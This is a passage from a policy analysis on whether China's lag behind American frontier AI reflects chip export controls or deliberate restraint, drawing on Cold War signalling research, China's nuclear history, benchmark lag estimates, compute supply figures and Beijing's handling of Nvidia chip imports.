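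The economic explanation did not always make Dulles less willing to negotiate, since a rival under strain may be open to a deal. In *Letter From John Foster Dulles to Eisenhower*, written after the Suez crisis of 1956, he told the president that Moscow might well accept a proposal under discussion because modern weapons were probably an even heavier expense for the Soviet Union than for the United States.

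Other evidence also softens Holsti's portrait. Ullrich finds in *American Perceptions of Destalinisation* that Eisenhower and Dulles changed their view of the Soviet Union, but only in 1956, after three years of change under Stalin's successors. Dulles told the National Security Council that Soviet behavior had improved and that the Soviets might in time become more civilized, even if their ultimate intentions were still bad. Holsti worked from public statements, and Dulles had reasons to sound more suspicious in public than in private because he was trying to hold an alliance together.

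American officials read some Soviet gestures correctly. In *Getting Your Message Across*, Bowen (2021) studied nine attempts at reassurance during the Cold War and judged that American policymakers assessed five of them correctly.

| Kind of signal | Correct American assessment | Incorrect American assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic arms control | SALT I and SALT II (talks on long-range nuclear weapons) | Disarmament proposals of May 10, 1955 |
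| Troop cuts | 1960 and 1988 | 1956 |
| De-escalation | Helsinki accords | Austrian State Treaty; Basic Principles Agreement |

Bowen picked the nine cases to test a theory, so five out of nine is not a success rate. Comparing the three troop cuts is more useful. All three were expensive and visible, yet American policymakers assessed the first incorrectly and the other two correctly, so cost alone cannot explain the difference. Bowen argues that policymakers believe a signal when the foreign leaders who send it put their own political position at risk, for example by acting against the interests of their military or other elites.

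A limit on AI training would not meet that condition if a chip shortage already kept Chinese developers below the limit, because Chinese leaders would run no political risk in announcing it.

### Experiments on reassuring signals

Historical cases cannot show what an official would have thought if the rival had acted differently, but survey experiments can, because researchers randomly assign which behavior each participant reads about.

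*The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) reports two such experiments with members of the American public. Both concerned the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in return for sanctions relief. Standard theory holds that a costly signal works because an insincere government would not make the sacrifice, and it assumes that every observer will recognize the sacrifice. The experiments tested whether people with different worldviews recognized it.

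Doves, who were already inclined to trust, changed their beliefs the most in response to costly signals, while hawks, who needed reassurance, changed theirs the least. The signals therefore pushed the two groups further apart. Kertzer and colleagues call the mechanism motivated skepticism, meaning that people accept information that fits their beliefs and look for reasons to dismiss information that does not.

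The United States had put Iran under heavy sanctions before the agreement, so a skeptic could say that Iran gave in because it had to. Someone inclined to distrust China could point to chip controls and make the same argument about Chinese restraint on AI.

In *Quick on the Draw*, another survey experiment, American respondents read about a foreign country either mobilizing or withdrawing troops. They saw the country as hostile when it mobilized even a small part of its army, but not as conciliatory when it withdrew a large part. If people judge AI development the same way, one new Chinese training cluster could outweigh the closing of several.

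Officials, who make foreign policy, might read signals more carefully than the public does. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) put a similar question to current and former members of Israel's parliament. Costly signals changed these politicians' judgments, as they changed those of the Israeli public. But the politicians differed widely in how credible they found the signals, and the differences followed their general outlook on foreign policy more than their military or political experience. The experiment tested threats, not reassurances, so it supports only one part of the earlier finding, which is that experience does not make people interpret signals alike.

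Officials also work in groups. In a large group experiment that Kertzer describes on his website, groups started with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did and changed it less when new information arrived. First impressions may therefore count for more than any later signal. This is discouraging in the case of the chip controls, because Washington's working groups on Chinese AI formed their first impressions when the main question was how well the controls were working.

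Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek ran parallel experiments in China and the United States to test whether imagining the rival's point of view reduces the biases that drive a security dilemma, in which one side's defensive steps alarm the other. The public in each country showed these biases. Taking the other side's perspective helped less than scholars had expected, and it could backfire when people felt that the rival threatened their own country's identity or goals.

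### When discounting is correct

A rationalist can accept nearly all of these findings and still deny that they show a mistake. If a lack of chips would slow China down even if it were racing, a slowdown is weak evidence of restraint, as the likelihood ratio of 1.19 in the earlier example shows. Governments also have reasons to pretend to be moderate.

Even the lopsided result in *Quick on the Draw* could be sound reasoning. Countries with peaceful aims seldom mobilize, but countries with hostile aims often send soldiers home to save money or buy better weapons. Even a small mobilization is therefore stronger evidence of a country's aims than sending soldiers home. Polarization can also be rational. A hawk and a dove who disagree about how often racing countries accept limits will draw different conclusions from the same limit, and each may be reasoning correctly from their own beliefs.

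Jervis points out that officials who see too much hostility might not serve their own values by correcting the habit. Wrongly distrusting a friendly state can start an unnecessary arms race, but wrongly trusting a hostile one may be far worse. The sensible choice depends on the probability of each error multiplied by the harm it would do.

Suppose that an American president has to decide whether to match a Chinese slowdown. Let p be the probability that China is restrained, M the cost of missing a real chance for mutual restraint, and F the cost of being fooled by a racing China. Matching the slowdown makes sense if:

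p × M > (1 − p) × F

In the earlier example, a slowdown without chip controls raised p to 0.69, so the president should match it if M is more than about 0.45 times F. With controls, p rose only to 0.23, and M would have to be more than about 3.3 times F. Even an unbiased president who thinks being fooled is twice as bad as missing a chance (M is half of F) would match the slowdown in the first case but not in the second.

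Discounting is sound only if the analyst's belief before seeing the evidence equals the average of the beliefs they might hold afterward, weighted by how likely each outcome is. In the example with controls, China slows down with probability 0.83, which raises belief in restraint to about 0.23, and keeps its pace with probability 0.17, which lowers it to about 0.06. The weighted average is 0.83 × 0.229 + 0.17 × 0.059 = 0.20, which matches the analyst's starting belief.

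An official who treats rapid Chinese progress as proof of racing must treat slow progress as at least slight evidence of restraint. Officials break this rule when they say that fast progress shows racing but slow progress shows nothing. Dulles also broke it, if his public statements reflected his real beliefs, because he counted Soviet hostility against the Soviets but never counted its absence in their favor.

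Jervis's last hypothesis describes the same fault. People overlook that evidence that fits their theory may fit another equally well. In 1940 the British and Norwegians detected German ships moving toward Norway. They expected the ships to try to break through the British blockade into the Atlantic, but ships invading Norway would take the same route at first. Each report seemed to confirm the prediction, so the invasion came as a surprise. Jervis says the observers should have been a little less confident, and that the longer the two routes coincided, the more information they needed to tell them apart.

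### How late the Soviet slowdown came to light

In the two best-documented disputes over whether a rival could not build more weapons or chose not to, both explanations fit the evidence for many years. One dispute concerned Soviet weapons purchases, which nearly stopped growing in the mid-1970s. For a long time, hardly anyone in Washington noticed the slowdown.

In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of the share of national output that the Soviet Union spent on defense, mainly because it had found that Soviet arms factories were less efficient than it had assumed, so the same weapons cost more to make. The new figure was easy to read as evidence of a greater military effort, though it did not mean that the Soviets had more weapons. That same year Team B, a panel of outside experts, reviewed the CIA's work and accused the agency of underrating Soviet ambitions.

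The CIA did not tell Congress's Joint Economic Committee until 1983 that Soviet weapons purchases had been almost flat since 1976. Part of the delay was unavoidable, because factories were still completing weapons that Soviet leaders had ordered years before, and analysts needed several years of low figures to tell a trend from a pause. But by 1983 the United States was well into a military buildup that its leaders had justified by citing the growth of Soviet forces.

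The draft NATO report discussed in the previous section did not conclude that the slowdown was partly deliberate until late 1985, about ten years after the slowdown began. By then the evidence distinguished choice from inability fairly well, but it was much less useful for identifying the reason for the choice.

American officials could not credit their buildup of the 1980s with a slowdown that had started years earlier. The chip controls, however, came first, so any later Chinese slowdown could be an American success.

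### China's small nuclear arsenal

China tested its first nuclear weapon in October 1964 and promised on the same day never to be the first to use one. For decades it built far fewer weapons than it might have. In the early 2000s it still had only about 20 missiles that could reach most of the United States, and they stood in fixed silos, where an American first strike might have destroyed them.

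In 1970, observers had good grounds for attributing China's small nuclear arsenal to inability. China in the 1960s was a poor country with few missile engineers, and political upheaval disrupted much of its scientific work. By 1995 that explanation no longer held, because China had the money and skill to build more.

Fravel and Medeiros (2010), in *China's Search for Assured Retaliation*, used Chinese-language sources to identify two main reasons why China had kept its nuclear arsenal small. Chinese leaders believed that nuclear weapons were useful for deterring an attack and resisting threats but not for fighting wars, and that a small number able to survive and strike back would be enough. Politics and organization inside China also held back new thinking about nuclear strategy. The argument rests partly on what happened after the early 1980s, when technical expertise grew and money became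 available, but leaders' beliefs continued to shape the force. If a lack of expertise or money had been the main limit, the arsenal should have grown once China had both.

China's production of bomb material supports this reading. China stopped making highly enriched uranium for weapons in the late 1980s and plutonium in about 1990, although it had working plants. A country that wants more warheads and cannot get them does not usually close its plants. China may have stopped as much to save money as for reasons of nuclear strategy, but it clearly chose to stop. That choice then became a constraint, because for years afterward the existing stock of plutonium limited how many warheads China could build quickly.

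Some American observers suspected that China's arsenal only appeared small. In 2011 a Georgetown University project led by Phillip Karber, a former Pentagon official, studied China's network of military tunnels and suggested that it might hide as many as 3,000 warheads. Specialists replied that China had never produced enough plutonium for anything close to that number. Plutonium production was hard to conceal, so estimates of it settled a question that counting missiles could not, since observers could not tell from above whether a tunnel was empty.

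Chinese leaders built few nuclear weapons mainly because they believed a few were enough, so most of what Fravel and Medeiros describe is not restraint. China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first comes closer, since it was at least partly meant to reassure. American planners gave the promise little weight because China could break it at any time without building anything new.

China's nuclear arsenal then grew quickly. In 2020 the Pentagon estimated that China had a little over 200 warheads. In 2021 independent researchers using commercial satellite images found roughly 300 new missile silos under construction. By mid-2024 the Pentagon's estimate had passed 600 warheads, and in its December 2025 report the Pentagon still expected China to have more than 1,000 by 2030.

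China could have expanded its arsenal in the 1990s or the 2000s, but it kept its production plants closed for most of that time. Its later expansion therefore fits better with a choice that depended on conditions than with a long-held desire for a large arsenal that it lacked the means to build. One such condition was confidence that a small force would survive an American attack, which weakened as American missile defenses and precision weapons improved. If this is right, the United States faced a Chinese arsenal that was small by choice for decades, and the fullest account of that choice appeared about ten years before China changed its mind.

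## Why Chinese frontier models lag

Chinese AI laboratories seem to use all the compute they can get, whereas China's nuclear arsenal stayed small for decades after the country could have afforded a larger one. The laboratories have far less compute than their American rivals, and Chinese companies have rented foreign data centers and bought smuggled chips to narrow the difference. Whether a shortage of chips is enough to explain the lag depends partly on how long the lag is, which evaluators disagree about.

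### Measuring the lag

Two of the main evaluators are Epoch AI, a research organization, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Both borrow a method from school testing called item response theory, which treats AI models as students and test tasks as exam questions. In the version that CAISI (2026) uses, a model of capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

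P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI fits θ and δ to the results of many models on many tasks. To measure the lag, it finds the American model with about the same θ and compares release dates. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that CAISI tested in April 2026, the match was OpenAI's GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. GPT-5.5, the best model in the comparison, scored 460 points higher than DeepSeek's model on CAISI's scale. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93 percent of the time.

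CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) uses the same method. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs its own tests, and NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports the results. Artificial Analysis, a private company, averages scores on economically useful tasks, using weights it chooses. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01, estimates the lag of Kimi K3 on both Epoch AI's index and Artificial Analysis's. The Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. The most recent estimate is in Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026), which cites Epoch AI.

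| Date | Evaluator | Chinese models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to December 2025 | Epoch AI | Best Chinese models | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Best open-weight models of any country | 4 months on average |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months overall, 4 in hacking skills |
| July 2026 | UK AISI, in NDTV | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
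| July 2026 | scaling01, on Epoch AI's index | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| July 2026 | scaling01, on Artificial Analysis's index | Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| November 2026 | Epoch AI, in Ahmed | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Most of these estimates fall between four and eight months. The exception is the Artificial Analysis figure for Kimi K3, which scaling01 attributes to how the company builds its index. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 percent of the index, which does not adjust for how hard each test is. Kimi K3 was very good at coding, but it did worse than a seven-month-old OpenAI model on FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems.

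People who claim that China has caught up usually cite percentage differences in scores. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the gap "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst who in October put the American lead on the LiveBench test at 3 percent, down from 15 percent earlier in the year.

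A model that trails by 3 percent on a test may still be many months behind if both models score near the maximum. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, they scored 44 and 78 percent. On the tests DeepSeek selected, its model appeared only about two months behind.

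Developers can also train for well-known tests. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says that many laboratories, not only Chinese ones, buy training data for benchmarks where they are behind, and that GLM-5.3 is probably narrower than its American rivals. Private tests are harder to prepare for, which is a good reason to give CAISI's results more weight. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda, and says that Artificial Analysis showed a steady gap where CAISI showed a widening one. But CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, which left it less room to slant them.

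Early reports on Kimi K3 gave very different impressions of how it compares with American models. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the best systems from OpenAI and Anthropic at front-end coding. Six days later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps in a simulated attack on a corporate network, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. When the evaluators asked for working exploits of 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest American models reached it 20 times on average. Because of Kimi K3's hosting setup, the evaluators ran only a few tests, all of them on hacking.

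It is harder to say whether the lag shrank during 2026. CAISI's estimate fell from eight months to six between May and July, but the tests listed for July do not include ARC-AGI-2, an abstract reasoning test on which DeepSeek V4 Pro had done badly, and some of the improvement may come from that change. UK AISI's estimate, which was six to ten months for most of 2025, also fell. On Artificial Analysis's index, the trend seemed to reverse in the autumn. In August, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each scored 60 points and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 63. By late November, Ahmed reported scores of 65 for the leading American model and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis had changed its method in between, so the growth in the gap from 3 points to 18 does not measure how much further China fell behind.

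All these figures depend on when companies release their models. As scaling01 notes, Anthropic employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before its announcement in April 2026. The true lag behind the best American models is therefore probably longer than the measured one. An American laboratory that holds back a finished model also makes China's lag look shorter.

### Where China's compute comes from

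Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. China's share includes chips it makes itself but not compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's supply of computing power and smuggled chips another fifth, according to the Hindustan Times. The remaining 55 percent or so comes from chips that Chinese companies imported legally or bought from domestic makers. These shares are imprecise, and other estimates suggest how far off they could be.

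Epoch AI estimated smuggling from cases in which chips left legitimate supply chains and from the market for them inside China. It ran many random simulations based on indictments and press investigations, which gave a total through 2025 of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100), with a median of 660,000. If the Institute's figure is uncertain by the same proportions, and everything else stays fixed, smuggled chips could make up 10 to 38 percent of China's supply. An earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) was even less certain, putting the smuggled share of the training compute that China acquired in 2024 between 1 and 40 percent, with a median of 10 percent.

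Epoch AI describes its median estimate as about a third of China's compute, which seems to contradict the Institute's estimate of a fifth. Part of the difference may come from whether the total includes rented compute. If rented compute is a quarter of the total, then a fifth of the total is more than a quarter of the chips physically in China.

Rented compute is also hard to count. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculated that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be adding more than 60 percent to China's own compute. Rented compute would then be about 38 percent of the combined total, well above the Institute's figure.

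ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up the known sources and estimated China's total compute at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A colleague then estimated how much compute Chinese AI services would need and got almost the same number. The second estimate is weaker confirmation than the match suggests, because the colleague had already seen the first and admits that the second involved much more guesswork.

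Estimates of China's domestic chip production agree on the order of magnitude. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and Feith cites an Institute for Progress estimate of 1 to 2 percent. McGuire assumed that Huawei could make twice as many chips as the highest public estimates and still got only 4 percent for 2026 and 2 percent for 2027. Nvidia's best chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025, and McGuire expects them to be seventeen times as powerful by late 2027. As a result, Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the largest American one, according to Epoch AI's estimates.

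Nobody knows China's supply of compute to within about 25 percent, but no plausible error in the estimates would bring it close to the American supply. An analyst can therefore be confident that Chinese laboratories are short of compute.

### What the executives say

At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American laboratories had ten to a hundred times as much compute as Chinese ones and spent much of it on next-generation research. In China, he said, "we are stretched to the limit just from meeting daily demand" (eWeek, *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race*, 2026). Serving existing users took up the vast majority of his company's compute, which left little for risky long-term work.

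In the autumn, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that training of the company's Hunyuan models would slow down and updates would come late. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, also told investors that autumn that his company's compute shortage could get worse over the next two years, the Hindustan Times reports. According to McGuire, DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to compute its biggest constraint, most recently in a December 2025 technical paper.

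These statements deserve some suspicion. A chip shortage is a convenient excuse for a disappointing product because it shifts blame from management to Washington. Executives' views also change with their companies' fortunes. Tang Jie of Z.ai warned in January that the gap might be widening. In June, when Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable model in early 2027, Tang replied that it "won't take that long".

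Chinese companies may also have reasons to understate the shortage. Bob Chen, a Shanghai investor, wrote a post called "China's AI Models Face Their Darkest Hour", which circulated widely in the industry until it was taken down, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*.

Companies' actions are better evidence of a compute shortage than their statements. Creative Strategies' *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips* reports that after the release of Kimi K3, Moonshot came close to the limit of its servers and stopped accepting new subscribers while it added capacity. Since this meant turning away paying customers, Moonshot was probably not exaggerating its shortage.

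No executive in these reports mentions safety as a reason for going slower, but this is only weak evidence that none of them had such a reason. An executive explaining a delay to investors would probably prefer to cite American chip rules, and a company under quiet instructions from Beijing might not be free to disclose them.

### The November 2026 rule as a natural experiment

The American rule of November 19, which requires licenses for large amounts of compute rented to Chinese companies, offers a better test than the lag itself. It creates a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes one condition and researchers watch how the people under study respond. The rule took away one source of compute from a known date. It followed a scandal at Nvidia, so its timing was unrelated to Chinese policy on AI safety.

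In the capacity model described earlier, losing chips lowers a country's output only if chips were the limit. If Chinese laboratories slow down because of the rule, they were probably already using all the compute they could get, and so were not holding back before November. If they lose a lot of compute and keep their pace, they may have had spare capacity, or they may have found other chips.

If China lost all its remote access, it would lose about a quarter of its compute, but the share lost from training could be much larger. By McGuire's figures, the compute needed for a frontier training run grows 4.2-fold a year, so losing a quarter of national compute would set China back by about two and a half months of growth. But a company that kept all its users would have to take the whole loss from training and research. Suppose 70 of every 100 units of its compute serve daily users and the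 other 30 go to training and research (an invented split, but in the spirit of Lin's remark). If the company lost 25 units, it would have 5 left for new models.

Moonshot is especially exposed to losing overseas compute because it rents its training compute and prefers foreign providers. People familiar with the company told Reuters that it expects the usual six months between its major releases to grow to twelve or more if it loses all overseas compute, and that data centers in China could not make up the shortfall. One of them estimated that its next flagship, Kimi K4, could slip to mid-2027. The Business Times reports that the company had already scrapped a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center and was looking for compute in Europe. If the estimates are right, Moonshot has no spare capacity to fall back on, but they are forecasts by anonymous sources,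 not observed delays.

The delay of Z.ai's GLM-5.5 is a poor test of the rule because it began before the rule could have cut off much compute. The person who spoke to Reuters blamed part of the delay so far on defenses against distillation, and said only that the rule might delay the model further. Meanwhile, Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, and claimed that a new design let it match models three or four times its size.

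The rule should affect Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance less. They are believed to have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips, they get priority for the best Chinese ones, and they can fund AI from their other businesses. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax make no profit and have to keep releasing models to raise money. For them, "stalling out is an existential risk", an analyst at the financial firm Morningstar told the Hindustan Times. That also makes them unlikely to slow down voluntarily.

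If compute is the limit, the smaller companies should fall behind the larger ones in 2027. Comparing firms would give stronger evidence than any single delay, but Lau's warning about Hunyuan already complicates that comparison, since Tencent is one of the companies with chips in reserve. Either its stockpile is smaller than outsiders think, or it is saving its chips for something other than training.

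The rule is only a few weeks old, so there is almost no evidence yet of its effect on capabilities. Companies trained their November models before it existed, and Moonshot's next major release was not due until January anyway. Laboratories may also find other sources of computing power. A consultant quoted by the Hindustan Times thinks middlemen could lease capacity in Japan or Kazakhstan, and a large stock of H200 chips is said to be in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's permission to import it.

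A forecast from before the chip rule could serve as a rough baseline. In July, scaling01 extended each laboratory's trend to estimate when it would match Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model of April 2026. Moonshot's trend reached that level in late December 2026, with a 90 percent interval ending on February 22, 2027. Z.ai's reached it about a week later, with an interval ending on April 21. If both companies miss those dates by a wide margin, something has slowed them down. The forecast could not show whether the chip rule was the cause, because American laboratories tightened their defenses against distillation in the same months.

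### Limits other than chips

Distillation saves compute because a laboratory does not have to discover everything itself. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its models to suspected distillation campaigns, and named Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai among the developers responsible. The same month, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of using distillation since 2024 to extract capabilities "worth billions". China's foreign ministry called the charge groundless (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*). Moonshot has denied that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance.

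If the accusations of distillation are even partly true, stronger defenses against it would slow Chinese laboratories even if their chip supply stayed the same. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that such defenses had slowed them, and that the company had started distilling models from Google and Meta instead, The Business Times reports. The effects of these defenses and of chip shortages are also hard to separate because each makes the other worse. A laboratory that can no longer copy other models needs more compute to reach the same result, just as compute is getting scarcer.

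Capital is another limit. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, more than 20 times the disclosed figure for China, though the Chinese figure probably leaves out much of the country's state funding, according to the Stanford report cited by Business Today. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. A lack of money could therefore slow a Chinese lab even if it could buy any chip it wanted.

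But the lack of spending partly results from the lack of chips. American cloud companies invest seven times as much in AI data centers as their Chinese competitors, and McGuire says this is mainly because Chinese companies cannot buy the chips to fill them. Some Chinese developers can also raise money. CAISI notes that Z.ai had only $105 million in revenue in 2025, but its market value rose about tenfold after it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, reaching $65 billion in July.

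Low yields at Chinese chip factories are largely an effect of export controls, which also cover chipmaking equipment and memory. The Hindustan Times attributes much of the trouble at SMIC, the foundry that makes Huawei's processors, to difficulty in getting advanced tools. CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, has begun to produce HBM3, a type of high-bandwidth memory that South Korean companies were already shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable. Epoch AI considers the supply of high-bandwidth memory the main near-term limit on Huawei's production.

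The bank UBS expects Chinese companies to supply nearly 90 percent of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 percent in 2025. That would make China less dependent on imports, but it might not end the shortage, because the domestic share also rises when imports fall.

Other supposed limits look less important. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian concludes that talent, electricity and data would not decide the race in the near future. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but cannot turn it into useful compute without advanced chips and memory. At the January conference, Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that Chinese researchers were very good at getting the most out of few chips, but lacked the "risk-taking spirit" to invent the next approach. The chip shortage may contribute to this caution, since a laboratory with little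 compute to spare has good reason to avoid risky experiments.

### Have efficiency gains offset the controls?

The main argument against this account is that scarcity made Chinese laboratories more efficient. Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, told Osmonbekov that these laboratories had found ways to make attention, the part of a language model that relates each piece of text to the others, about ten times less demanding. He thinks they did so because they had less compute, while American laboratories at first just used more. The Bloomberg Intelligence analyst behind the 3 percent figure likewise credits Chinese researchers' skill at fitting models to domestic hardware, and doubts that the controls do much. If both analysts are right, something other than chips must now explain the lag.

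A rough calculation can test this. Suppose that the two countries used equally good methods and that capability depended only on compute. The United States has about seven times as much compute as China by Epoch AI's shares. If frontier training needs grow 4.2-fold a year, a country with one-seventh of the compute would trail by

ln 7 ÷ ln 4.2 ≈ 1.36 years, or about 16 months

Lin's lower figure, a tenfold difference, implies a lag of about 19 months, while most evaluators measured four to eight months. The calculation is crude, since a country's total stock of chips is a poor guide to the size of its largest training run. But the discrepancy is so large that Chinese laboratories must have made up a good part of their disadvantage somehow.

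Chinese laboratories could have limited their lag through efficiency, distillation or rented compute, and the lag data do not show which they used. An efficient method helps a follower catch up only while the leader isn't using it. Chinese laboratories release many of their best models openly, so American laboratories can study the methods and run them on far more chips.

The measurements support a limited version of the efficiency argument. Chinese laboratories have kept pace with a fast-moving frontier even as the hardware gap has grown, but they have not caught up on any of the broad indexes that adjust for difficulty. How long the lag would be without the controls is unknown, because Epoch AI's comparison starts in 2023, after the first chip rules. The evidence should improve over the coming year, because American companies and the US government are now closing off distillation and rented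 compute at the same time. The lag should stay near six months if efficiency was the main reason Chinese laboratories kept pace, while an increase to a year would mean that distillation and rented compute mattered more.

The lag is shorter than would be expected from a simple shortage of compute, so there is no extra delay that only deliberate restraint could explain. This does not rule out restraint, because a safety limit set above what the chips allow would not affect the lag.

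Chinese companies rent computing power, stockpile chips and distill other developers' models because they want to go faster, but the government may have different aims. Beijing has in effect blocked imports of the H200 chip even as Chinese laboratories complain of a shortage. Chan told Congress in April 2026 that China's path in AI reflects both limits on compute and capital and the government's priorities, which favor efficient models and wide adoption over a single race to the frontier.

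## What China has chosen for itself

Beijing is responsible for some of China's chip shortage. On two occasions, the US government cleared an Nvidia chip for sale to China and the Chinese government told its companies not to buy it. Chinese officials have also put more effort into spreading AI through the economy than into building the most capable model. Blaming China's whole lag on chip controls would overlook these choices. But few of them count as restraint, because China mostly made them for other reasons.

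### Turning down Nvidia's chips

In July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia said it would be able to sell its weaker H20 chip to China again, China's internet regulator summoned the company. The official reason, according to Yicai's *China's Cyberspace Watchdog Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Security Risks* (2025), was to protect Chinese users' networks and data. Fortune (2025) reported a more specific worry, that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely. Nvidia disputed this.

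The regulator told companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba to stop ordering H20s, and China's main economic planning agency then asked firms to stop buying Nvidia chips altogether. Notebookcheck also reports that senior officials had found Commerce Secretary Lutnick's July 15 remarks insulting. In August, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) described official notices that discouraged use of the H20, most strongly for government and national security work.

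Beijing's security worry may have been more than a pretext. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it had deployed technology to track the location of its chips, the Hindustan Times reports. But Beijing was worried about American access to Chinese data centers, not about what a powerful model might do. A government with that worry would still try to train the same models on other chips.

The Chinese government at first treated the much stronger H200 the same way. In mid-January 2026, as the Trump administration formally approved exports, Chinese customs authorities told customs agents that the chip could not enter the country. Officials also summoned technology companies and told them not to buy it unless necessary. They gave no reasons, according to The Business Times' *China's customs agents are told Nvidia's H200 chips not permitted*. The usual explanations are bargaining and self-reliance,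 but officials may simply have been undecided. Chinese companies had meanwhile ordered more than two million H200s, about three times Nvidia's inventory.

Beijing relented a little in the summer. In July, *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reported that the government planned to let selected companies buy limited numbers of H200s. Analysts thought the aim was to "temporarily ease the frontier training bottleneck" until Chinese chips improved. Buyers had to explain why a Chinese chip would not meet their needs. The first deliveries came by late August, but *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) notes that companies had to keep most of the chips the US had licensed them to buy outside the mainland. By early November, several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 chips, and about 600,000 more were still in Hong Kong, according to *Nvidia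 chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026).

The conditions Beijing set are good evidence of its motive. AsiaOne relays a report that officials would allow H200s for training but wanted companies to favor Chinese processors for inference, which means running finished models. A government worried about dangerous models would have done the opposite, because training makes models more capable. Beijing seems to have wanted to create a market for Chinese chipmakers while hindering frontier training as little as possible.

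That loss could still be large. An H200 has about the same processing speed as an H100, so 600,000 of them would add roughly a fifth to the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimated for all of China. They could replace most of the rented compute that the November 2026 rule could cut off.

The 600,000 figure comes from two anonymous sources, though, and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* puts the company's licensed sales to China at $2.4 billion for the quarter that ended in October. At the January price of about $27,000 each, that would pay for about 89,000 chips. Eastland and Ford, in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*, also count only 272,000 chips licensed for sale to four Chinese companies as of May. Washington approved other buyers too, and Nvidia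 may have sold more in earlier quarters, but the stockpile could be well below 600,000.

Beijing lowered China's computing capacity below what Washington would have permitted, so anyone who judges the American controls by the shortage of chips in Chinese laboratories will overestimate their effect. But the purpose of Beijing's policy is to let China develop AI at full speed later without depending on American suppliers, so it does not count as restraint. The policy is likely to lapse once Chinese factories can supply the laboratories, whether or not the United States has become more careful with AI.

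Beijing may not get many more chances to refuse Nvidia's chips. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that in November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping chips of the H200's generation to China. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Beijing can still decide whether to admit the chips in Hong Kong. If it admits them now that rented compute is harder to get, it will confirm that it was willing to give up compute only while its laboratories had other sources.

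### Is China racing to general AI?

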